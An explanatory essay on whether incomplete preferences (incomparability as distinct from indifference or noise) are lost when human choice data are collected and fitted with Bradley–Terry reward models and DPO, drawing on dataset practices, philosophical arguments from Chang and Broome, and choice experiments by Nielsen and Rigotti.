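# Whether incomplete preferences can be removed from human choice data when training or evaluating models

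## How undecided answers disappear from choice data

Human choice data are records of which option people picked when asked to compare two or more. Developers use these records to train language models to produce the kind of reply that people tend to pick. They also use them to evaluate finished models, ranking them by how often people prefer one model's replies to another's.

Someone who reads two replies may find each good in its own way, be unable to say which is better, and still not regard them as equally good. Economists and philosophers call such preferences incomplete. Preference datasets usually don't show them, because either the rater had to pick a side or the developers discarded the undecided answer, marked it as a tie, or filled in a winner afterwards. Whether this removal matters depends on what the undecided answer meant.

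### Preferences with gaps

A person's preference relation is the set of all ordered pairs of options $(x, y)$ for which the person finds $x$ at least as good as $y$, written $x \succsim y$.

- The person strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ ($x \succ y$) if $x \succsim y$ holds and $y \succsim x$ does not.
- She is indifferent between them ($x \sim y$) if both hold.
- They are incomparable for her if neither holds.

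A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim z$ always imply $x \succsim z$. Neither property implies the other, and a person's preferences can be transitive even if she leaves many pairs unranked.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job for a risky one. Reply A works through the user's savings, monthly costs, and how long they could go without income. Reply B hardly mentions money and helps the user think about what kind of work would suit them. A rater reads both and cannot rank them. She then reads A+, which is reply A with a small arithmetic error corrected. She clearly prefers A+ to A, but she still cannot rank A+ against B.

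Her answers are consistent, and they imply that A and B are incomparable for her rather than equally good. If she were indifferent between them, any improvement to A would make her prefer it to B. The correction improved A, but she still did not prefer A+ to B.

An undecided answer also differs from a missing comparison. A rater gives an undecided answer when she looks at A and B and presses "cannot compare" or skips the question. This is ambiguous evidence about her preferences, since she might do the same out of indifference, fatigue or confusion about the task. A missing comparison is a pair that nobody showed her. Missing comparisons are common because a thousand replies to one prompt make 499,500 pairs, which would be expensive to have rated. There would be just as many if her preferences were complete. Filling in a missing comparison means predicting her answer, but filling in a winner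 for A and B replaces the answer she gave.

### From comparisons to scores

A typical record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two replies and a label for the winner. To learn from such records, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (Their title speaks of "incomplete block designs", which concerns missing comparisons and has nothing to do with incomparable options.) Each reply $y$ has one score $r(y)$, and the chance that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

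$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the leader 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison this is

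$$L = -\big[\mu_1 \log P(y_1 \succ y_2) + \mu_2 \log P(y_2 \succ y_1)\big],$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the shares of the label that go to each reply and add up to one. If the rater picked $y_1$, the label is $(1, 0)$ and the loss keeps falling as $y_1$ pulls ahead. If the label is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns such a score, usually after training on this loss. Developers then train a language model to produce replies that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or use the scores to judge other models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ as the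 score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. This score is a constant times the log of the ratio between the reply's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the model that training started from.

Scores are numbers, and of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal. Whatever the data looked like, the fitted scores therefore describe someone with complete and transitive preferences. There is no way to score the three replies so that A+ comes out above A while B stands in no order to either. The closest the formula comes is a probability near one half, and that is also how it represents a tie. So even a dataset that kept every "cannot compare" would lose them at this step, unless the developers changed the model. (Some extensions do give ties a probability of their own.)

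The theoretical case for a single score comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent preferences that satisfy a few axioms, including completeness. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that essentially none of these axioms hold for the people who label data. He lists preferences that drift, depend on framing, run in circles or have several dimensions, but doesn't explicitly mention incomplete preferences. However, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that measured preferences may stop being comparable with one another as the setting grows more complex.

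### Where the undecided answer goes

Most of the removal happens earlier than the fitting, while people collect and clean the data. Five operations do the work, often in combination.

| Operation | What becomes of "I can't rank A against B" |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | The rater cannot say it, because the form accepts only A or B. |
| Deletion | The developers leave the pair out of the dataset. |
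| Half-vote coding | A and B get half a vote each, as if they had tied. |
| Imputation of a full ordering | A rule or a model places A, A+ and B in one ranking. |
| Majority label | Several raters vote, and the winner of the vote becomes the label. |

Forced choice is the hardest to notice afterwards, because it leaves no undecided answers in the dataset. Meta used this term for its own method in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters picked one of two replies and then graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Even unsure raters had therefore already made a choice, and the pair went into a collection of about 1.4 million comparisons with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The grades preserved some of the hesitation, because the training loss called for a smaller gap in score where the grade was weak. On test pairs about helpfulness,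 the reward model for helpfulness agreed with the raters 80.7% of the time when they had called their choice significantly better, but 54.7% of the time when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure, where chance would give 50%. Meta's developers attributed this to subjectivity and to the fine details raters rely on in close cases. The accuracy figures would look much the same if many of those raters had no preference to predict, so they can't be used to decide between these explanations.

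*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) still gave its 16 annotators only two buttons, with no way to declare a tie. They were comparing long research reports, and one such report can easily be better than another in some respects and worse in others. According to the guidelines, a majority vote among at least three annotators per pair would resolve any remaining ambiguity.

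Other interfaces offer a middle option, but it rarely means "incomparable". On the five-point scale that Lambert gives as typical of public model rankings, the middle point is a tie, "about the same". A rater who cannot rank A against B has to misdescribe her view to choose it, and may well do so. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer, with separate labels for a tie and for "Both bad / cannot judge". But the second label also covers two wrong replies, malformed replies and items that no one could judge reliably, so it can't be used to identify the raters who found two good replies incomparable.

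*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the founding papers of the field, is also the clearest case of deletion. In its experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. "Equally good" became the label $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while pairs marked "unable to compare" were left out of the database. People could therefore distinguish indifference from incomparability, but only indifference was recorded. This may have mattered little for clips that short. The experiments also used artificial raters, which answered according to the game's true score and so had complete preferences by construction.

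*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) combines forced choice with deletion. Raters graded their chosen reply as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and the developers trained only on pairs with the top two grades. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes this rule for DPO, but the Llama report also applies it to reward modelling. The developers describe the discarded pairs as "samples with similar responses", which fits near-duplicates but not A and B. Although A and B are nothing alike, a rater with no firm view of them would probably choose one of the two lowest grades, and the pair would then be discarded too. Chen and colleagues call such discarding wasteful, but acknowledge that ordinary DPO performed worse in their experiments when close pairs were left in.

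The amount of data lost by dropping undecided answers varies by dataset and can be large. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong a preference is, uses MultiPref, a dataset with four separate annotations for every pair. After overlong texts are removed, ties make up 26.32% of the annotations. The experiments ignore these ties in both training and testing, so the test scores cannot show any harm caused by dropping them.

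Half-vote coding keeps an undecided pair in the data but records it as a judgment that the two options are equal. Christiano and colleagues coded "equally good" answers this way, which is hard to fault because an indifferent rater's answer means the two scores should be equal. It becomes a problem when raters who could not compare the options also chose "tie". *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) drops ties in its main analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two models, and then recounts them as half-votes and as votes against one fixed model of each pair. The estimated lead of one model over another changes depending on which rule is used.

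Developers can impute a preference without asking a human. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen2, a Chinese family of language models, sampled several replies to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a preference pair for DPO. Developers can also derive a ranking from human answers. Llama 3's raters sometimes edited the reply they had chosen, and the training data then contained the order "edited, chosen, rejected". The edit turns A into A+, and the rater presumably does prefer A+ to A. But the order also places A+ above B. If she chose A over B almost arbitrarily, correcting the arithmetic in A adds a second preference against B to the data. The filter on strength should catch many of these cases, provided that raters honestly mark such choices as weak.

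A more elaborate version appears in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well reward models judge research reports. Judge models score reports against a rubric, and these scores are used to rank groups of two, three or four reports on the same question. For one of the two source datasets, the score is a weighted average of comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and the benchmark keeps a group only if at least three of these four criteria agree with the ranking by average. This removes pairs in which each report wins on two criteria, but a pair that splits three to one may stay, with a definite winner. PhD holders and students then removed groups where their own judgment diverged completely from the scores, leaving 331 groups. In the ranking task, a reward model gets credit for a group of three or four only if it reproduces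 the whole order.

Majority labels can make individual raters' indecision look like disagreement between them. If three raters who cannot rank A and B are each made to choose, two might pick A and one B, which makes the label A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe reducing split votes to one label as the standard approach. A dataset can instead record the two-to-one split, but they point out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent it only by moving the two scores closer together. Other developers treat a lack of consensus as a defect in the item. The annotators of *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset that covers several media besides text, reached no consensus on 15% of the samples, and its developers removed them.

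NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these operations. The team collected three to five annotations for each of more than 40,000 pairs of replies, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) with no zero. They removed a pair if any annotator answered that neither reply was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three annotations closest to one another, dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Two slight preferences for one reply and one slight preference for the other average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The dataset records that zero as "A = B", although the scale did not let annotators rate two replies as equal. The released files include these pairs, but the team left them out when training its reward models.

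## How incomparability differs from indifference and from noise

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning about A, A+ and B the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces it to Ronald de Sousa, who stated it in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference. In Chang's example, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and finds neither better. An extra $1,000 in salary makes the legal career better than it was, but doesn't seem to make it better than the career in philosophy.

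Such answers have rival explanations. The rater may not know which reply is better, or "better" may be too vague to rank the two. She may have a definite preference but one too weak for her to notice, or she may report it with random error. What developers lose by removing her answer depends on which explanation is right.

### The argument step by step

Philosophers usually state the argument in terms of which option is better. For choice data, the relevant version is about what the rater prefers, and it has four premises:

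- She does not prefer A to B.
- She does not prefer B to A.
- She prefers A+ to A.
- She does not prefer A+ to B.

Suppose she were indifferent between A and B. Then $A^+ \succsim A$ and $A \succsim B$, so $A^+ \succsim B$ by transitivity. If $B \succsim A^+$ held too, then $A \succsim B \succsim A^+$ would give $A \succsim A^+$, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. She would therefore have to prefer A+ to B, but she doesn't. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, they are incomparable for her.

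The conclusion follows only if all four premises compare the options in the same respect. Chang points out that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. If the rater compares A+ with A for accuracy, but compares both with B for usefulness, the conclusion doesn't follow from her answers. The covering consideration can be broad, and Chang allows it to be a bare list of everything that matters in a career, provided that the list stays the same throughout. If a form contains only the question "which reply is better?", the rater may use a different covering consideration for each comparison.

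The premise that A+ is better than A is the hardest to deny, because the two replies differ only in one corrected arithmetic error. Improving one part can make the whole worse, as when more pleasure makes a life less balanced, but correcting arithmetic is unlikely to have that effect. Most objections are to the claims that neither A nor B is better than the other and that A+ is not better than B.

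### When the rater is merely unsure

Perhaps one reply is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the rater can't tell which. This objection is serious because the argument is most convincing for very different options, which are also the hardest to compare correctly.

Chang answers with the example of someone who tries a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. Since the question is only how the drinks taste to her, it is hard to see what fact she could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade by the time one drinks the tea, so Chang added an example of someone looking at two dresses side by side. A rater comparing two long replies is more like the drinker, because she can read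 only one at a time even if the screen shows both.

How well Chang's answer applies to raters also depends on what developers ask them. Raters who are asked which reply they like better have roughly the same authority as the coffee drinker. But when the question is which reply is more accurate, or would help the user more, raters may be undecided only because they don't know the answer.

Chang thinks people can sometimes know that neither option is better, even when the question isn't about their own tastes. She imagines a committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates have shown in their writing. Its members study the work in detail, seek opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks such judgments are always mistaken has to explain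 why people make the mistake so systematically. Her argument is fairly convincing for a committee this thorough, but less so for a rater who has read each reply once.

She also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. She imagines two very different careers and raises the salary of one in small steps until it goes from clearly worse than the other to clearly better. She assumes that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. At some salary, then, the career must be neither worse nor better, since otherwise one dollar would have made the switch. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, adding fifty cents would make the varied career better and removing fifty cents would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the assumption, so the careers can't be equally good either. The weak point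 is the assumption about the dollar, which resembles the claim that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not being bald.

### When "better" is vague

John Broome thinks the cases in the argument are cases of vagueness. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he starts with an example about colours. If you compare a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple, some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely aren't, and those in between have no definite answer. Broome analyses vagueness through "sharpenings", which are precise ways of drawing a vague line. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

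One sharpening of "better" might give most weight to practical advice and rank A above B, while another might give most weight to helping the user reflect and rank B above A. Both rank A+ above A. On this view, neither A nor B is definitely better, and the correction needn't change that. But it also isn't definitely true that A is not better than B, because A is better on one sharpening. The argument's opening premises therefore fail, even though the rater's answers are what one would expect. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objects on these grounds that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. In a later reply to the vagueness view, Chang accepts that the argument by itself is consistent with vagueness.

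Broome also argues that there is usually only vagueness in such cases, with no room for definite incomparability. If B is gradually improved, and some versions in the middle of the range are definitely neither better than A, worse than A, nor equal to it, then just above them would be a version that is definitely not worse than A but not clearly better. Broome finds this puzzling because that version already has a higher standing than A. Under his "collapsing principle", a version in this position must definitely be better than A, which leaves no room for the middle group.

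Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. For example, when the philosopher Luke Elson chooses a holiday, he prefers any large country to any that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle wrongly implies that France is definitely better. Broome considers the example contrived and still treats the principle as some evidence in ordinary cases. His other main argument is that vagueness best explains what goes wrong when someone's successive choices leave her with an option worse than one she turned down.

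Chang replies that borderline cases and hard comparisons differ when someone has to settle them. If Herbert is a borderline case of baldness and Jack has to classify him as bald or not bald, Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill's coin lands the other way, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack and Jill have to say whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin flip doesn't settle it. They can still argue about the answer and about how much weight each aspect of creativity deserves. Chang concludes that such comparisons are not borderline cases of the familiar kind. A defender of the vagueness view could say that value words are vague in a special way that leaves room for argument, but Chang thinks they would then have to explain what this kind of vagueness is.

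This dispute matters less for coding the rater's answer than it might seem to. A dataset that records B as tied with both A and A+ is mistaken whether Broome or Chang is right. A and B are not definitely equal on either view, and no sharpening makes both A and A+ tie with B, because A+ is better than A on every sharpening.

### A fourth relation

Chang doesn't think the small-improvement argument proves incomparability. Most philosophers assume that two things are comparable only if the first is better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. She argues that two things may instead be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable.

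Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they aren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to the dreadful "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small change in a single respect could make two very different, comparable things incomparable. If it can't, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, although none of the usual three relations (more, less or equally creative) holds between those two.

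This argument has the form of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Some philosophers, including Elson (2014) in *Heaps and Chains*, have questioned it for this reason. Chang answers that not every argument of this form is faulty, and again relies on the difference between these cases and borderline ones.

Chang also accepts that small changes sometimes matter. Suppose you and I have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another. If nobody can weigh your well-being against mine, we can call one situation better than the other only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The two situations are then incomparable, but raising your 9 to 10 makes the second better than the first. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases in which people can balance the relevant considerations against each other. A rater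 can presumably balance financial advice against help with reflection to some extent, so Chang might well say that A and B are on a par for that rater. They still count as incomparable in the sense used here, which doesn't rule out parity.

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's view, as Andersson and Herlitz summarise it, one thing is better than another if rationality requires people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if rationality permits people to prefer either. Two raters who disagree about A and B could then both be reasonable, but developers who keep only the majority label would treat one of them as mistaken.

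### Differences too small to notice

The derivation above assumed that indifference is transitive. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) questioned this assumption on the grounds that people can't discriminate perfectly between utilities. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose she has 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so that the last has five. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

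In a semiorder, each option has one utility, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which we can set at 1:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(x) > u(y) + 1.$$

Let the utilities of A, B and A+ be 5, 5.5 and 6.2. The rater prefers A+ to A, because the difference is 1.2. But B is only 0.5 above A and 0.7 below A+, so she has no preference in either of those comparisons. All four premises hold, even though a single utility function ranks the three replies completely. Seeing this pattern once therefore doesn't show that no such ranking exists.

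Chang discusses imperceptible differences only briefly. She grants that an unnoticed grain of sugar may make one drink sweeter than another, but points out that anyone can taste the difference between coffee and tea. Replies A and B are also plainly different. This answer is incomplete, since the rater could see every difference between them and still be unable to tell that one is slightly better overall.

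Further comparisons can help. Suppose someone improves A+ again to make A++, and the rater notices this improvement too. In a semiorder, A++ must then be more than 2 above A. She didn't prefer B to A, so B is at most 1 above A, and she must therefore prefer A++ to B. If she still can't rank A++ and B, her preferences don't form a semiorder.

Another test is to improve B as well, so that she prefers B+ to B. If A has at least as much utility as B, then A+ is more than 1 above B, so she must prefer A+ to B. If B has more utility than A, she must prefer B+ to A for the same reason. If she can rank neither A+ against B nor B+ against A, she doesn't fit the model, even if the threshold differs from one reply to another. A threshold could still explain her answers if it depended on which two replies she is comparing, perhaps growing as they become less alike, but that is hard to distinguish from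 an inability to compare them.

### Several utility functions at once

Economists represent incomplete preferences with more than one utility function. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise two classic theories, one for tastes and one for beliefs. Robert Aumann's theory of 1962 keeps the other axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern but drops completeness. A person has a set $U$ of utility functions, and for any two gambles $p$ and $q$,

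$$p \succsim q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E[u(p)] \ge E[u(q)] \ \text{ for all } u \in U.$$

Here $E$ is the expected value, given known probabilities. If $p$ has a higher expected value than the other option under one function in $U$ and a lower one under another, the person can't rank the two options. She is indifferent only if their expected values are equal under every function. If $U$ contains a single function, her preferences are complete.

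Choosing between two replies involves no gambles, so we can compare their utilities directly. Suppose the rater gives each reply a mark out of ten for its financial advice, $f$, and another for how well it helps the user reflect, $g$. She is sure that both matter but has no settled view of how much. Let one utility function give $f$ 70% of the weight and the other give it 30%, with the rest going to $g$.

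| Reply | $f$ | $g$ | $u_1 = 0.7f + 0.3g$ | $u_2 = 0.3f + 0.7g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| A+ | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

A+ beats A under both functions, so the rater prefers it to A. Both versions of A beat B under $u_1$ and lose to it under $u_2$, so she can't rank either against B. Adding the utility for every weight between 30% and 70% to the set would change nothing, because each is a weighted average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ and so preserves any ranking on which they agree.

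The example also fails the tests for a semiorder. Raising the financial mark of A+ from 9 to 10 gives it utilities of 7.9 and 5.1, so it doesn't beat B under $u_2$. Raising B's mark for reflection from 8 to 9 gives B+ utilities of 4.1 and 6.9, and the rater can't rank B+ against A. She could rank A+ above B if A+ also included enough about the user's interests to raise its mark for reflection above 5, because it would then beat B under both functions.

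Truman Bewley's theory has the same structure but applies it to beliefs. A person has one utility function and a set of probability distributions, and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution. Suppose that the user who asked about changing jobs values the steady job at 50, and the risky one at 100 if the company survives and 10 if it fails. With a survival probability of $\pi$, the risky job's expected utility is $10 + 90\pi$. If he can say only that $\pi$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6, this expected utility ranges from 37 to 64, so he can't rank the two jobs. A raise that increased the value of the steady job to 55 would make that job better than before but wouldn't settle the choice.

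Uncertainty alone doesn't produce this result. If the user thought the company had exactly a 50% chance of survival, he would value the risky job at 55 and prefer it to the steady job at 50. Likewise, a rater who doesn't know whether a reply is accurate can have complete preferences if she can assign a probability to its being accurate, but they may be incomplete if she can't.

Raters may have incomplete preferences for either reason, or for both. The economists Galaabaatar and Karni combined the two theories in 2013, so that an option must do at least as well as another under every pairing of a utility function with a probability distribution. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that more information may help someone with imprecise beliefs, but it won't help someone who has the facts and doesn't know how to weigh them.

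### One utility function with random error

The most common model in machine learning explains undecided behaviour without incomplete preferences. A person has one utility function but doesn't always choose the option with the highest utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ is

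$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[U(c)]\big).$$

When $\beta$ is zero, choices are completely random, and as $\beta$ grows, the chooser comes closer to always picking the best option. For a choice between two replies of known utility, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $r = \beta U$.

Suppose that a rater, asked many times, picks A over B half the time and picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 90% of the time. Under the model, the even split means that A and B have the same score. A+ therefore leads B by as much as it leads A, and she should pick A+ over B 90% of the time too. If she instead picks A+ over B only about half the time, no set of scores can reproduce her choices.

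A set of utility functions doesn't predict what she does when she has to choose between A and B unless we also assume something about how she decides. She might let $u_1$ decide sometimes and $u_2$ at other times. If each decides half the time, she picks A over B half the time, A+ over B half the time, and A+ over A every time. Or she might always choose the reply on the left, or keep repeating her first choice, and then her choices could look consistent. So choices that never vary don't prove that her preferences are complete.

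| Account of why she has no preference between A and B | Repeated forced choices between A and B | A+ against B, if she prefers A+ to A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, without error | No prediction | She prefers A+. |
| One utility function with a fixed threshold | No prediction | She may have no preference, but two noticeable improvements are enough. |
| One utility function with Boltzmann error, equal utilities | She picks each half the time. | She picks A+ as often as she picks it over A. |
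| Set of utility functions | No prediction without a rule for choosing | She may have no preference, even after several improvements. |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention more flexible models of error called random-utility models, in which a person's utilities vary at random and she always chooses the option with the highest utility at the time. If the same random variation affects A and A+ together, such a model can also predict that she chooses A+ over A every time but over B only half the time. A rater who chooses at random whether to follow $u_1$ or $u_2$ fits this description exactly. In the random-utility model, she has a complete preference when she chooses, although it may be different tomorrow. If the options are instead incomparable to her, she has no complete preference and picks one because she has to. Developers can't tell which is true from forced choices alone, however many they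 collect. If the form let her decline to choose, she would have no reason to do so in the first case and a good reason in the second.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, say that someone prefers one option to another only if her attraction to it persists for a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. By that definition, a rater whose choices keep changing lacks a preference. If a preference is instead whatever she would choose at the moment, she has one, and it fluctuates. Cailloux and Destercke acknowledge that one could treat purely random fluctuations as error around complete preferences. They think this defence fails because people's choices also shift systematically with the wording of a question or the method of asking it, which random error alone would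 not explain. Such shifts could still come from a consistent bias acting on complete preferences, so they are clearer evidence against the simple error model than for incompleteness.

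## Detecting incomplete preferences in experiments

A forced choice between replies A and B is consistent with most of these accounts. A rater who picks A may prefer it, be indifferent, or find the two replies incomparable, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out that this practice relies heavily on the assumption that preferences are complete. If someone with complete preferences picks A over B, she must find A at least as good as B, although she may be indifferent. Without the assumption, that inference fails, because she might have picked A without being able to rank the two. An experiment on completeness therefore has to record something besides a single pick, such as every option a person would accept or what she would give up to avoid choosing.

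### A third option can separate the two cases

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that the preferences people reveal by choosing need not be complete, contrary to a common belief. They argue that choices can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness if we look at more than one set of options, because a third option shows the difference, as in the small-improvement argument.

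Suppose that we could observe every reply she would be willing to choose from a set, and that she is willing to choose a reply unless she prefers another one in the set. As before, A+ is reply A with its arithmetic corrected.

| Replies on offer | She would choose, if indifferent between A and B | She would choose, if A, A+ and B are as in the small-improvement argument |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
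| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+ or B |

Both columns show the same result for the pair A and B. They differ only when A+ is offered, because the indifferent rater then rules out both A and B, while the rater with incomplete preferences rules out only A.

The right-hand column violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice. The rater accepts A when B is available, and she accepts B when all three replies are available. Under the axiom, she should then also accept A from all three, but she doesn't, because A+ is better. Eliaz and Ok replace this axiom with a weaker one that allows her answers. She may now reject a reply only if she accepts another reply from the same set and never accepts the rejected reply when that other one is available. She never accepts A when A+ is available, so she may reject A.

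The method has two limits. It works only if the experiment includes a third option that affects A and B differently. Otherwise, an incomparable pair looks like an indifferent one. It also requires a record of every option a person would accept, and most forms record only one. An experimenter could ask the same question many times and count every option the person ever picks as acceptable. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice*, apply Eliaz and Ok's method to choices that vary in this way. But this works only if the person's choices vary because they have no strict preference. Someone who thinks the person has one utility function and makes random errors would not count every pick as acceptable.

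### Asking people what they don't know

An experimenter can also offer an "I don't know" button. If nothing depends on the answer, people have little reason to answer carefully. If pressing the button means that a coin flip decides what they receive, some may press it because they want a coin to decide.

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to avoid both problems in an online experiment with over 1,300 participants, 639 of them in the main sample. Participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, while another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants compared each of these two with 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

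The experiment had an unusual payment rule. If the computer selected this part of the experiment for a participant's bonus, an algorithm estimated her preferences from her answers and used them to pick a gamble for her from a question she had never faced. The algorithm used her strict preferences and ties but ignored questions she marked "I don't know", so she could control which questions were left out of the estimate. She therefore had a reason to answer when she knew her preference, and to mark "I don't know" when a guess might distort the estimate.

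In the main sample, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Undecided answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons, and about 7% even among the participants who gave any. The most undecided participant gave 17 undecided answers in 50 questions.

Participants seem to have understood the difference between a tie and an undecided answer. When a question showed the same gamble twice, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Undecided answers were also more common for gambles with very different payoffs, while ties were more common for similar ones. We would expect this pattern if people find it hard to trade a large gain in one outcome against a large loss in the other.

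Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether undecided answers were consistent with a person's other choices. For example, if someone can't rank a gamble against the $14 and $2 gamble, she shouldn't prefer the $14 and $2 gamble to a third one that pays more than the first whatever the word turns out to be. Between 78% and 87% of the relevant strict preferences passed checks of this kind. But ties did about equally well, at 79% and 89%, so the checks show that undecided answers were mostly consistent with other choices, but not that they differed from ties.

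Uncertainty about the word of the day apparently didn't cause most of the indecision. Participants who were unsure how likely a verb was gave an undecided answer somewhat more often than those who were sure (43% against 36%). When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with known probabilities, the share was 37%, almost the same as in the main sample. They conclude that people were mainly unsure of their tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take.

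Another 200 participants compared gambles with payoffs that depended on $x$ and $y$, two unknown amounts between $0 and $20. Two of the questions also put these amounts inside arithmetic expressions.

| Gambles compared | Preferred one | Ranked them the same | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $x) | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($8, $x) | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| ($14, $x) and ($14, $y) | 13% | 51% | 36% |
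| First pair with arithmetic | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Second pair with arithmetic | 39% | 11% | 51% |

Here 76% of participants gave at least one undecided answer. This is good evidence that people will press the button when they find a comparison too hard, and that the 3% in the main experiment wasn't simply due to distrust of the algorithm. It is weaker evidence about how often a rater finds two long replies incomparable, because these gambles were hard due to missing numbers and awkward sums, while replies A and B are hard to rank because each has different strengths.

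### The same people with only two buttons

Every participant also made the same comparisons in a forced-choice format. Participants who didn't know which gamble they preferred, or who ranked the gambles equally, were instructed to pick the answer that fitted best. If a participant's bonus depended on one of these questions, she received the gamble she had picked.

Forced choice made people less consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti found that 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity. When people could also report a tie or say that they didn't know, 1.7% of their strict preferences violated it. Including ties raised that rate to 3.3%, which was still significantly lower than the forced-choice rate.

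They say that incompleteness and indifference can explain about a third of the violations under forced choice. They base this on the finding that 29% of the violations involved a pair that the same person had marked as tied or undecided in the freer format. But 22% of the cases without a violation also involved such a pair. The difference is only seven percentage points, so a third looks more like an upper limit. Incompleteness alone probably explains less, since people reported ties more often than undecided answers.

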